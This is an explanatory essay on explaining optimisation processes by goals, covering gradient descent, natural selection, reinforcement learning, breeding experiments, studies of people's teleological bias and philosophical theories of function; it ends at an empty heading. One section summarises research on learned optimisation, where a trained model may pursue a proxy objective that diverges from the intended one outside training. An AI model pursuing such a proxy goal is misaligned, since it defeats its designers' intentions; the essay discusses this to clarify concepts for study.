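# Explaining Optimisation Processes by Goals: Uses and Limits

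## Optimisation processes and explanations by goals

An optimisation process changes something step by step in a way that tends to improve some measure. In natural selection, for example, organisms tend to become better suited to their environments over generations. In neural network training, a program adjusts the network's numbers many thousands of times, and the network's errors tend to shrink. People commonly describe both processes in terms of purposes. They say that evolution gave birds wings to fly, that gradient descent looks for the minimum, or that the model wants reward.

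Most readers take in such sentences without stopping to ask what the goal word refers to. When Anna goes to the shop to buy milk, it refers to something definite: Anna thought about milk before leaving, and would have gone elsewhere on hearing that the shop had run out. What plays that part is different for the bird's ancestry, the training program and the trained model, and depends on how each process works.

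### Gradient descent

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of them. To train a network, engineers write an objective function, which assigns a number to each possible setting of the parameters. Engineers then try to maximise or minimise this number. When smaller is better, the number is called the loss. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest locally.

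A single parameter is enough to show the method. Let the parameter be w and the loss w², so that the smallest possible loss is 0, at w = 0. Suppose w starts at 3, where the loss is 9. The slope of w² at any point is 2w, which here makes 6. The rule subtracts from w the slope times a step size that the engineer has picked, say 0.1:

new w = 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4

The loss falls from 9 to 5.76. At w = 2.4 the slope is 4.8, so the next step takes w to 1.92 and the loss to about 3.69. Each step reduces w by a fifth, so w approaches 0 but never reaches it.

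The calculation used only the present value of w, the slope at that value and the step size. It did not use the number 0, where the minimum lies. The program contains the loss function, but it does not represent where that function is lowest, and the update never compares the present position with a destination. With a step size of 1.1, the same rule moves w from 3 to −3.6 and then to 4.32, while the loss rises from 9 to 12.96 to 18.66. With a step size of exactly 1, w alternates between 3 and −3 indefinitely. Anyone who took "looks for the minimum" literally would expect the program to correct its course in these cases, but it does not.

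A model with billions of parameters has a slope for each parameter instead of a single slope. The list of these slopes is called the gradient, and engineers usually estimate it from a small batch of examples at each step. The rule is otherwise the same. Researchers have to measure real training runs to find out how closely they resemble a steady walk downhill.

### Natural selection

Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that some variants tend to leave more offspring than others. Suppose that dark beetles in a population each leave, on average, eleven surviving offspring for every ten left by a pale beetle, and that dark beetles have only dark offspring and pale beetles only pale. If 1 per cent of the beetles are dark at the start, just over half are dark after 50 generations and more than 99 per cent after 100.

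In gradient descent, an engineer writes down a loss function, but natural selection among the beetles has no written objective. Biologists speak of fitness, the expected reproductive success of a type of organism in a given environment, but they calculate it from births and deaths, and the beetles breed and die whether or not anyone calculates it. If the bark of the local trees turned paler, the dark form might become the less fit one without any rule having changed. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) defines natural selection as differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations, and calls it a mechanistic process, though one that accounts for structures directed to an end. On that account, animals have wings because their ancestors' forelimbs helped them to survive and breed, and their descendants inherited those forelimbs, not because anyone gave them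 wings.

The language of goals has caused confusion about natural selection for as long as the theory has existed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the theory independently of Charles Darwin, complained in a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866 that intelligent readers kept supposing that selection must require an intelligent chooser, as a breeder's selection does. He blamed the term itself, the constant comparison with breeders, and Darwin's habit of writing about Nature as a person. Nature, he wrote, "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones". He proposed using Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead, though he admitted that he was prone to personifying nature himself.

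Darwin, replying on 5 July 1866, agreed that "survival of the fittest" had advantages but objected that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. It is awkward, for example, to write that survival of the fittest preserves a variation, as one can of natural selection. This grammatical point helps explain why evolution is so often described as if it had goals. English sentences usually need a subject that does something, and a writer who supplies one for evolution is already partly treating it as an agent. Darwin eventually used both expressions, adding Spencer's phrase to the heading of the chapter on natural selection and at thirteen places in the text of the fifth edition of the *Origin of Species*.

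*Optimisation*, a more recent forum post on selective and predictive processes, restates Wallace's point. Bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic and a hacker who finds a way into a secure system both get past a barrier. The hacker was guided by predictions about what would work, while the bacteria got past because those that happened to be resistant survived. The post groups gradient descent with the bacteria, and a commenter objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no culling and no competition. The objection is right about the mechanism, since the update computes one direction and takes it. But another commenter is also right to reply that both processes work locally, with little or no foresight. Phrases like "looks for" and "in order to" suggest foresight.

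### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring process returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. For example, a model might choose between two answers, A and B. In one of the simplest versions of the method, a single parameter θ sets the odds, with θ = 0 giving each answer a 50 per cent chance. If the model starts at θ = 0, chooses A and receives a reward of 1, the algorithm raises θ by the step size times the reward times a factor that measures how strongly θ affects the chance of A, here 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of A rises to about 62 per cent. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 38 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. Practical systems add much to this method, such as estimates of how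 much reward will follow later, but the reward still determines how the parameters change.

The textbook statement that the agent's objective is to maximise total reward correctly describes the problem that engineers set, but it does not imply that the trained model wants reward. In the example, the reward multiplied an update, and the model never received it as an input. A model could come to represent its reward and choose actions for the sake of it, but only evidence about that particular model can show whether it has.

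### Four things that "goal" can refer to

Much of the confusion arises because one word covers four different things:

- what a designer wants
- the function that the algorithm contains, such as a loss or a reward rule
- the direction in which the process in fact tends
- what the finished product pursues, if it pursues anything.

The four need to be separated only when they differ, as they do in poultry breeding. The breeder wants the whole flock to lay as many eggs as possible. The breeder's rule counts the eggs of each hen and lets the best layers reproduce. But the best layers in a coop turn out to be the birds that peck and cannibalise their neighbours, as Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023). The process therefore tends towards aggressive hens and can reduce the total number of eggs. The hen's own goal in pecking a cage-mate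 is presumably not to rank high in the egg records.

Quail breeders have measured a gap of this sort. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on growing rabbits, describes an experiment in which researchers bred two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. In one line, they selected only on direct effects, meaning the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. In the other, they used an index that also counted the genes' effect on the weight of the birds around it. After 23 cycles of selection, the first line had gained no weight, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. The second line gained 0.52 grams per hatch. These changes are small and have wide margins of error (0.15 deaths and 0.25 grams), but the explanation is clear enough. In the first line, selection did improve the direct effects, but the social effects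 got worse and cancelled out the gain.

Changing the rule had a much larger effect with hens. Muir and colleagues housed each family of hens together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected whole families based on the group's performance. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the level of unselected hens living one to a cage. Tiokhin and colleagues report that egg laying rose from 91 to 237. Although the breeder's aim was the same as before, the direction of the process changed with the written rule.

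The best-known distinctions for machine learning come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper separates what a system is optimised to do, its "purpose", from what it optimises for, its "goal", and points out that every trained system has a purpose but many have no goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

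Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward rule gives 1 for reaching a door. A rule that gave 1 for reaching something red would have produced identical scores throughout training, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the agent has learned to reach doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to either. "Reaching red things" would be a proxy, meaning that it coincides with the intended objective during training but can diverge from it later.

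Hubinger and colleagues also use four terms, but these do not match the four senses above one for one. The programmers' intended goal is the designer's aim, and the "base objective" is the function in the algorithm. The other two terms describe the product. The "mesa-objective" is the objective that a trained model uses in its internal search, if it has one, and the "behavioural objective" is the one that its behaviour appears to serve. They have no separate term for the direction in which training tends. This is a serious omission for natural selection, which has no designer and no written function, so that most of what can be discussed is the direction of the process.

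### Two kinds of explanation

A goal-based, or teleological, explanation accounts for something by the end it serves or tends towards, while a mechanistic explanation gives the prior causes and steps that produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. For example, "w moved towards 0 because the loss is lowest there" is a goal-based explanation, while "w moved from 3 to 2.4 because the slope was 6 and the step size 0.1" is mechanistic.

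Many biologists and philosophers distrust goal-based explanations. The biologist Ernst Mayr, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, listed four reasons why they remain controversial: they seem to bring in a special life-force, to let future outcomes cause present events, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to ascribe a mind where there is none. The worked example illustrates the worry about backwards causation, since w moves because of the slope at its current value, 3, and not because of the minimum at 0, which it has yet to reach.

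Still, the goal-based sentence about w is useful for prediction. For the loss w², each update multiplies w by 1 minus twice the step size, so w approaches 0 from any starting point as long as the step size lies between 0 and 1. Someone who knew only that the rule "looks for the minimum" could correctly predict where every such run ends up without doing any arithmetic. In that range the minimum is an as-if goal, meaning a goal ascribed because it predicts behaviour, with no claim that anything represents or wants it. At a step size of 1.1 the prediction fails, and only the mechanism explains why. An as-if goal requires only a range of conditions in which its predictions are correct, so it doesn't depend on any of the theories philosophers have proposed about what could make talk of purpose literally true of a thing without a mind.

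### Where the landscape came from

Writing about optimisation often describes an objective function as a terrain of hills and valleys, where height stands for loss or fitness and the process is a traveller moving over it. The traveller usually goes down in machine learning and goes up in biology, but the difference is only a change of sign.

The method is older than the picture. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, a French mathematician, published gradient descent in a note of 18 October 1847. He wanted to calculate the orbits of heavenly bodies, which meant solving equations in six unknowns, as Lemaréchal (2012) recounts in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*. Cauchy took a function u that is never negative and equals zero at the solution, and set out to make it smaller and smaller. If X, Y, Z and so on are the slopes of u in each of its variables, and one subtracts from each variable a small number θ times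 its slope, then

new u ≈ u − θ(X² + Y² + Z² + …)

The bracket is a sum of squares, so for a small enough θ the function must fall unless every slope is already zero. Applied to the worked example above, the formula predicts a drop of 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, but the real drop was 3.24 because the slope changes along the way. Cauchy argued from formulas and did not use the image of a mountain. He asserted that repeated steps would converge to a minimum but gave no real proof, and he promised a further paper that, as far as Lemaréchal can tell, never appeared.

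Biologists' picture of evolution as a landscape of peaks and valleys dates from 1932, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright addressed the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. According to *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008), Wright had set out his theory mathematically the year before, and the organiser, his mentor E. M. East, feared that biologists would not follow it without pictures. Wright drew a contour map on which every point stood for a combination of genes and the contours showed how well adapted each combination was. He estimated that an accurate drawing would need about 9,000 dimensions, but he used two. He wrote that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak. He saw the problem of evolution as how the species could then cross a valley to reach a higher peak.

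Pigliucci objects that the map does not strictly make sense, because gene combinations are discrete and no measure of distance lets one arrange them on a flat sheet with smooth contours between them. He also asks why reaching a higher peak should count as the problem of evolution, since a species that survives where it is has no need to move. The question is fair, because a summit on the map makes a population that stays below it look as if it has failed.

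Scientists used surfaces to represent quantities before anyone described optimisation as a traveller crossing one. Kellogg (2021), in *The Mountain in the Machine*, traces scientific surfaces back to the 1870s, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell sculpted one in clay to show how energy, entropy and volume are related. By 1944 the logician Haskell Curry, who worked on aiming guns for the US Army, was describing Cauchy's method in terms of "natural valleys" and steps towards "the goal". The earliest full version of the traveller story that Kellogg found is from 1962, by the control engineers Arthur Bryson, who had lived in Colorado and climbed in the Rockies, and Walter Denham. They compare their procedure to climbing a mountain in dense fog, always in the steepest direction, at the risk of ending on a lesser peak without ever knowing it.

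The fog is the most accurate part of the comparison, because it hides everything except the slope underfoot, and the update uses only the slope. The comparison is least accurate about the climber, because Bryson and Denham's "we" set out for the summit and can be wrong about having reached it, whereas the calculation that took w from 3 to 2.4 involved no belief about where the bottom was.

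## Experiments on why people see goals in natural processes

People see goals even in the movements of simple shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They made the film by cutting the figures from cardboard and moving them slightly between exposures. They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the actions of living things, usually people but birds in two accounts, and nineteen of the women wrote a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who goes indoors to get out of the way. The one woman who used almost entirely geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" at the end and described it breaking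 through the walls after "finding no opening".

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the figures as people, and asked what kind of person each one was and why it acted as it did. The answers agreed closely. Thirty-five women called the large triangle aggressive, quarrelsome or something similar, and 33 explained that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the others had come to kill, and in another it was a father quarrelling with his wife over their child. Since the questions asked what kind of "person" each figure was, only the first group's answers show what viewers do unprompted.

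None of this shows that anyone believed a triangle had a mind. The filmmakers' own list of scenes includes a fight and two chases, so the women were picking up something that people had put there. More importantly, Heider and Simmel explain that they used a few human terms in that list because a purely geometrical description would be "too complicated and too difficult to understand". "The large triangle chases the other two around the house" replaces a long table of positions and speeds, and it lets a reader guess what will happen next, whether or not the reader believes that triangles have minds.

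Movement that nobody designed can also look purposeful. In Death Valley, California, light winds and thin sheets of melting ice push stones along the ground. The stones leave long, nearly straight tracks, as though they had set off by themselves along the shortest route to somewhere. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) uses these stones to illustrate how readily people read choice into movement.

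### Infants and efficient movement

The stones' tracks look purposeful partly because they are so direct. Experiments with infants suggest that people respond to this efficiency before they can talk. Researchers time how long infants look at events, because infants tend to look longer at those that go against their expectations. In the detour task, which Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe in a review, infants aged 6 to 12 months repeatedly watch something go over or around an obstacle to reach a target. The experimenter then removes the obstacle, and the thing either travels straight to the target or repeats its detour.

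In the original experiment, reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. When the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a new, straight path, even though the jump was already familiar. Infants in a comparison group, who had first seen the jump with nothing in the way, looked equally long at both.

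The result also holds in younger infants and with a subtler difference. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes a 2017 experiment in which Liu and Spelke showed 20 six-month-olds a character leaping over a tall barrier, then replaced the barrier with a low one. The infants looked for an average of 16.25 seconds when the character jumped as high as before, and 11.35 seconds when it jumped just high enough. A replication by video call with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months found averages of 19.68 and 14.08 seconds. Efficiency may even matter more to infants than physical possibility. According to the review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants aged 6 to 8 months looked longer at someone needlessly moving objects aside before reaching for a target than at someone whose arm bent around an obstacle in a physically impossible way.

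The five-second difference shows that infants tell the two movements apart, and the comparison group makes it hard to attribute this to a dislike of jumping. It doesn't show that infants think the circle wants anything. Csibra and Gergely themselves suggested, in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), that an infant can work out what should happen from the end point and the obstacle alone, without supposing that the actor has beliefs or desires. In this report's terms, the infant would be predicting with an as-if goal. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, which extended the method to two shapes passing a ball to each other, leaves open whether infants think they are watching real agents or treat the shapes as characters in a fiction.

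Optimisation processes offer much the same cue. The parameter w and the beetle population in the earlier examples take different paths in different circumstances but arrive at the same kind of result, so an observer who relies on that pattern will see a goal there too. This is an extrapolation, because the infants watched shapes and people for a few minutes, not a population changing over generations.

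### Purpose statements judged at speed

Adults who have learned some science generally know that the sun does not shine for anyone's benefit. *The human function compunction* (Kelemen and Rosset, 2009) tested whether they are still drawn to explanations that give natural things a purpose. Each undergraduate judged a series of explanations as good or bad under a tight time limit, a moderate one, or none. An answer that becomes more common under time pressure is probably one that people ordinarily hold back when they have time to think. Hurried students accepted more of the false purpose statements, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", but made no more errors on control items, such as the false physical explanation that hills form because floodwater freezes.

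Scientists are a harder test of this tendency because their profession rejects explanations of nature by purpose. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked 80 physicists, chemists and geologists from top-ranked American universities to judge statements true or false, either quickly or at their own pace. The hurried scientists accepted more of the false purpose statements than the unhurried ones did, but remained highly accurate on the control items. Undergraduates and members of the public of the same age as the scientists also accepted more false purpose statements when hurried, and both groups accepted more overall than the scientists did.

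In a second study by Kelemen and colleagues, humanities scholars did no worse than the scientists, which suggests that knowing physics and chemistry doesn't explain the scientists' lower acceptance of purpose statements. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the humanities scholars also accepted more purpose statements under time pressure, but fewer overall than college students. So a long education seems to lower acceptance whatever its subject, or else the people who stay in universities accepted fewer such statements to begin with. Comparing groups at a single time can't show which explanation is right.

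All those participants lived in the United States, where religious talk of a creator is common and could have taught them the habit. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance* (2017), therefore ran the test in Mandarin on 105 students in Beijing. Each student judged 100 sentences. Thirty were false purpose explanations of nature, such as "Germs mutate in order to become drug resistant" and "Moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion", and the other 70 were a mix of true and false controls. The hurried students had at most 5.3 seconds per sentence, which pilot tests had shown was just enough time to read and respond. Compared with the unhurried students, they made 14 per cent more errors on the purpose explanations and 6 per cent more on the controls. The difference between these increases was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

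In *Means to an end*, Davenport and Coley (2025) used a shorter version of the task at Northeastern University as part of a study of moral judgement. They analysed the answers of 157 psychology students, after excluding 58 who had failed attention checks or not finished. One group had to judge each sentence within two seconds, while the other had to wait ten seconds before answering. Out of nine false purpose statements, the hurried students accepted 5.86 on average and the delayed students 4.52, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation.

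Davenport and Coley also tried to get some of the students thinking about purposes beforehand. These students read a short text that defined teleology and explained where it is and isn't appropriate, then made up purpose explanations, for example of why candles have wicks. They went on to accept fewer false purpose statements than students who had read an unrelated passage (4.66 against 5.55), although the researchers had expected them to accept more. The most likely reason is that the text worked as a small lesson, since it told students explicitly that some purpose explanations are wrong.

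### Does haste uncover a default?

Kelemen and colleagues conclude that purpose-based explanation is a cognitive default, which education teaches people to override but does not remove. The finding behind this conclusion is fairly solid. Rottman and colleagues mention one unpublished failure to replicate it, but they also cite an independent replication in Ireland, and Davenport and Coley's replication also came from outside Kelemen's laboratory. It is much less certain that "default" is the right word for what these experiments found.

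Consider the control items, which are there to show that hurried people are not merely careless. All 30 purpose sentences in the Chinese study were false, so a student who leaned towards answering "true" when rushed would get more of them wrong. The controls were a mixture of 40 false sentences and 30 true ones, and the same leaning would add errors on the false ones while removing errors on the true ones. Suppose that haste made students 14 percentage points more likely to answer "true" to everything. Errors on the purpose sentences would rise by 14 points, and errors on the controls by only

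(40 × 14 − 30 × 14) / 70 = 2 points

or by 8 points if the students were already getting all the true ones right. Rottman and colleagues reported a rise of 6. If their percentages are read as points, a general lean towards agreement could produce a result much like theirs without any special attraction to purposes. The American undergraduates provide some evidence against this explanation, since their controls included false physical statements such as the one about floodwater, and haste did not increase their errors on the controls. It would help if every such study reported its true and false controls separately.

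The wording of some test sentences is a further difficulty. In "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", both facts are true, since trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it. Only the words "so that" make the sentence false, and in ordinary English they can also introduce a mere result. A hurried reader who checks the facts and skips the connective will answer "true". That mistake is unlikely with the sentence about hills and frozen floodwater, which have no obvious connection. The objection applies less to the sentences about germs and moss, which use "in order to". That phrase is hard to read as introducing a mere result, and so is its Mandarin translation. One of the controls, "Oceans have waves because they contain a lot of saltwater", also joins two true statements with a false link. The comparison would be much fairer if all the controls were like that one.

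Rottman and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, who think that people like purpose explanations because these express how things in nature depend on one another. To say that earthworms tunnel in order to aerate the soil is, on this view, mainly a way of connecting worms with soil. The proposal makes a prediction about China, where adults more often group things by their relations, putting a monkey with a banana and not with a panda. Chinese students should accept more purpose statements than Americans even with unlimited time. What evidence there was pointed weakly the other way. But a comparison between countries is also a comparison between translations, and after collecting the data the team discarded 11 of the 100 sentences as ambiguous in Mandarin. (Keeping them in would not have changed the overall pattern.)

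If people see purpose by default and have to hold that response back, those who are better at holding back automatic responses should accept fewer purpose statements. Rottman and colleagues tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Stroop performance had almost no correlation (0.06) with acceptance of purpose statements. However, students who knew more biology or earth science accepted fewer false purpose statements, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.30 respectively. This fits the default account, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that people fall back on a purpose when they don't know the mechanism.

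The unhurried answers are also hard to explain on the default account. Davenport and Coley's delayed students had at least ten seconds for each short sentence and still accepted half of the false ones, so a lack of time to correct a first impulse can't explain those errors. And since no group answered at a normal pace, the gap between the hurried and delayed students could be due as much to the enforced wait as to the time pressure.

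Religious belief does not seem to explain the results, since hurried Chinese students showed the effect even though they came from a largely non-religious population. Within that sample, belief in gods had no detectable relationship with accepting purpose statements (a correlation of 0.08). This is weaker evidence, because the students' average rating of their belief was 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a relationship is hard to detect when hardly anyone believes. Upbringing can still change how often people give such explanations. Rottman and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which secular Jewish children were much less inclined than orthodox ones to say that kinds of animals and people exist for a purpose.

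Schooling also appears to matter. Casler and Kelemen (2008) compared two groups of Roma adults from one community in Romania, one with formal schooling and the other with little or no training in science. The unschooled adults chose purpose explanations for non-living natural things more often than their schooled neighbours or American adults did. This could be because schooling suppresses a default preference for such explanations, or because the unschooled adults had never heard the physical explanation or were less used to test questions.

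These experiments show that educated adults in at least three countries accept many false statements about purpose in nature, and accept more of them when rushed. They do not show that people think of a purpose first and a cause only afterwards. Even so, the first finding means that when a writer says evolution "wants" something, readers will often accept the sentence without asking how the purpose came about.

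### Design and selection

Accepting such a sentence is not always a mistake. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that teachers have been worrying about the wrong thing. "We have a heart in order to pump blood" can be a good scientific explanation, provided that hearts exist today because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Kampourakis focuses on the history a speaker has in mind, since the same words can go with a true history or a false one.

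Kampourakis's example is a population of beetles in a mostly brown habitat. Some generations ago it included both green and brown beetles, and now all are brown. Someone may say that nature, or God, made the green beetles turn brown so that birds would not find them, or that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide. Kampourakis calls both explanations design teleology, because each attributes the colour to an intention or a need. Selection teleology is the explanation that birds ate the green beetles more often, so the brown ones left more descendants. The beetles are still brown "for concealment", but only in the sense that concealment made brown beetles more successful in the past. Philosophers have built a general theory of function on this idea. Kampourakis adds that the function is the part of the explanation with predictive value. Someone who knows that brown spread because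 it hid the beetles can predict what to expect in a different habitat, but could not do so from the genes for brown alone.

Of the four things that "goal" can refer to, design teleology either assumes a designer's wish, though there was no designer, or attributes an aim to the beetles themselves. Selection teleology does neither and describes what past selection favoured.

Most of the sentences in the speeded tests are still wrong under Kampourakis's distinction. Moss does not grow on rocks because stopping erosion helped its ancestors, and the sun has no ancestors. But the distinction does expose a limit of the method. When a participant presses "true" for a sentence about birds or germs, researchers can't tell which history, if any, the participant has in mind. To find out, they have to ask people to explain their answers, as teachers and classroom researchers do.

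### Does goal language harm understanding?

Wallace feared that Darwin's wording would mislead readers, and Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) tested a similar concern with children in *Anthropomorphizing Science*. They gave each of 88 children, aged 5 to 12, one of three kinds of story about how animals had changed. One kind described what the animals wanted, another described what they needed to survive, and the third explained natural selection accurately. When the children then interpreted the change themselves, those who had heard about wants were the least likely to do so in a scientifically accurate way, while those who had heard about needs did about as well as those given the accurate account.

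This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban all purpose language from classrooms, and slightly awkward for Kampourakis, who counts explanations by need as a form of design teleology. Legare and colleagues suggest that talk of needs may serve as a scaffold for learning about selection. This seems plausible, because "The beetles needed to hide" at least directs a child's attention to the birds, and the child can later learn that the birds ate the beetles that failed to hide. "The beetles wanted to be brown" directs attention to the beetles' minds, which had nothing to do with the change. However, the experiment measured how children interpreted the change after hearing the stories, not whether children who start with needs ever move on to selection.

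In *The impact of direct challenges to student endorsement of teleological reasoning*, Wingert, Bassett and colleagues (2022) tried to change the purpose-based ideas that students brought to an undergraduate course on evolution and human health. The professor lectured on the difference between design-based and evolutionary explanations, using examples such as the giraffe's neck and walking on two legs. Students took three weekly quizzes in which they had to find and correct design-based statements. They also looked for such statements in their reading, in one another's remarks and in the professor's own.

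The researchers compared 51 students in this course with 32 in a physiology course taught by the same professor. Over the semester, acceptance of unwarranted purpose statements fell in the evolution course, while understanding of natural selection and acceptance of evolution rose, relative to the physiology course (p ≤ 0.0001). To avoid measuring the same thing twice, they removed six questions with a teleological theme from the test of understanding. At the start of the semester, how strongly students endorsed purpose statements predicted how well they understood natural selection.

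But these numbers can't show that challenging purpose explanations helped. Students had chosen their courses, and the physiology students knew that they were the control group. More importantly, the physiology course did not teach evolution, so the 51 students in the evolution course ought to have understood evolution better by the end than the 32 in physiology, even without quizzes on teleology. A convincing test would assign students at random to two versions of the same evolution course, only one of which included the challenges. Wingert and colleagues reasonably describe their study as exploratory.

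Two incidents from the course show how hard Kampourakis's distinction is to apply. Some students objected to a sentence by the biologist Daniel Lieberman because it said that adaptations "evolve to promote" health only in so far as health helps individuals to have more surviving offspring. The class decided that this was legitimate shorthand, since the surrounding paragraph described natural selection. On another occasion, a student said that walking on two legs evolved so that early hominins could get about with less energy, and the class decided that this was design teleology. But the class had only that one sentence to judge by, and someone who believed that individuals who spent less energy on walking left more offspring would say the same thing.

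A study of younger children gives some reason to doubt that purpose-based ideas are an especially serious obstacle. In 2020 Kelemen's laboratory at Boston University reported on 220 American second and third graders whose own teachers had taught them natural selection from a picture storybook about imaginary animals called piloses. Before and after the lesson, the children explained in writing how other imaginary animals had changed. In one case, the animals' arms had become longer over many generations, and the fish they ate, which had once swum throughout a river, now stayed near the bottom. Many children began with purpose-based ideas, most of which included a false mechanism, such as the animals growing longer arms by trying.

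After the lesson, the children improved on every measure of understanding. Those who had started with openly purpose-based explanations were held back no more than those who had started with other serious misunderstandings. The researchers were unsure how to explain this. The children with purpose-based ideas also tended to know more facts about biology, which might have offset a real handicap. Some of the other misunderstandings might also have assumed a purpose, even though the children had not used words like "so that". Both suggestions are reasonable, but the second makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because almost any wrong idea about adaptation could contain an unstated assumption of purpose.

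Purpose language also has benefits that a test of misconceptions won't detect. Varella lists several, including brevity in teaching and the new questions biologists raise when they ask what a trait is for. Varella concludes that removing such language from biology altogether would be neither feasible nor advantageous, and warns that a total ban can backfire. The few experimental results are consistent with a modest version of that conclusion. Stories about what animals want misled children, but stories about what animals need did not. A short text on when purpose explanations are appropriate also made university students more critical of false ones.

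The same advice can mislead students when teachers carry it too far. Kampourakis suggests that, for teaching purposes, it may be useful to assume that all functions result from selection, while acknowledging that some don't. Students who accept this will stop attributing functions to a designer, but they may also come to think that every feature of an organism exists because it was useful. Wingert and colleagues count that belief among the errors they want to correct, since chance also changes populations.

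Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on how learners picture gradient descent, though one would be easy to run. A teacher could tell one group of students that the algorithm "looks for the minimum", give another group only the update rule, and ask both what happens to w when the step size is 1.1. If the phrase misleads students, more of the first group should answer that w settles at 0. The results from biology are a poor guide to the outcome because a training run, unlike a beetle, has a designer. A student who sees a purpose in training is partly right, but has the harder job of working out whose purpose it is.

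## Philosophical accounts of goals without a mind

Whether a process without a mind can have a purpose depends on what having a purpose requires. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several conditions that a heart, a salmon or a training run might meet. Each condition works for the cases its author began with but gives an odd result in at least one other.

### There because of what it does

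The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an influential condition for functions in 1973. *Function and Teleology*, by Garson, states it as follows: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped blood, so the explanation does not need the future to act on the past. The thumping sound of those earlier hearts did nothing to keep hearts in existence, so it is a side effect rather than a function.

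Wright wanted one analysis to cover both organs and artefacts, but his analysis is so general that it assigns functions to things that plainly have none. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks a noxious chemical, which knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and it knocks them out because it is there, so on Wright's analysis its function is to knock out scientists.

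Many philosophers responded by making selection part of the condition. On the selected-effects theory, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it over alternatives. The leak was not selected over alternatives, so it has no function. This is the theory behind Kampourakis's "selection teleology".

The repair creates its own problems. A new tool has a function on the day someone makes it, before any selection among tools. William Harvey wrote in 1628 that the heart's function was to circulate the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published. If the theory defines the word "function", Harvey must have meant something else by it. Some defenders reply that they analyse only what modern biologists mean, but Garson points out that many modern biologists use "function" for what a trait does now, whatever its history.

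Other traits are left over from past selection. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a rudimentary eye that it can't see with. Selection once favoured the eye for sight, which is partly why it still exists. Some philosophers count only recent selection, to avoid concluding that the eye's function is sight. One of them, Paul Griffiths, defines "recent" as a period long enough that a trait contributing nothing would have started to shrink.

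Gradient descent fits Wright's analysis better than it fits the selected-effects theory. A parameter in a trained network has roughly the value it has because that value helps lower the loss. But the selected-effects theory applies only to things with a track record, and a new parameter value has none. When w moved from 3 to 2.4 in the earlier example, the program had never tried 2.4. Some philosophers extend the theory to artefacts by saying that a designer imagines several versions and selects one, but the update rule doesn't compare versions either.

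A thing can also have a function without having a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because only behaviour and processes have goals. A behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and they may differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they do this to keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright called the goal. He took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks escape from predators is the more likely benefit, but agrees that what the behaviour tracks can differ from what selection favoured it for.

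### Programs, marbles and flightless birds

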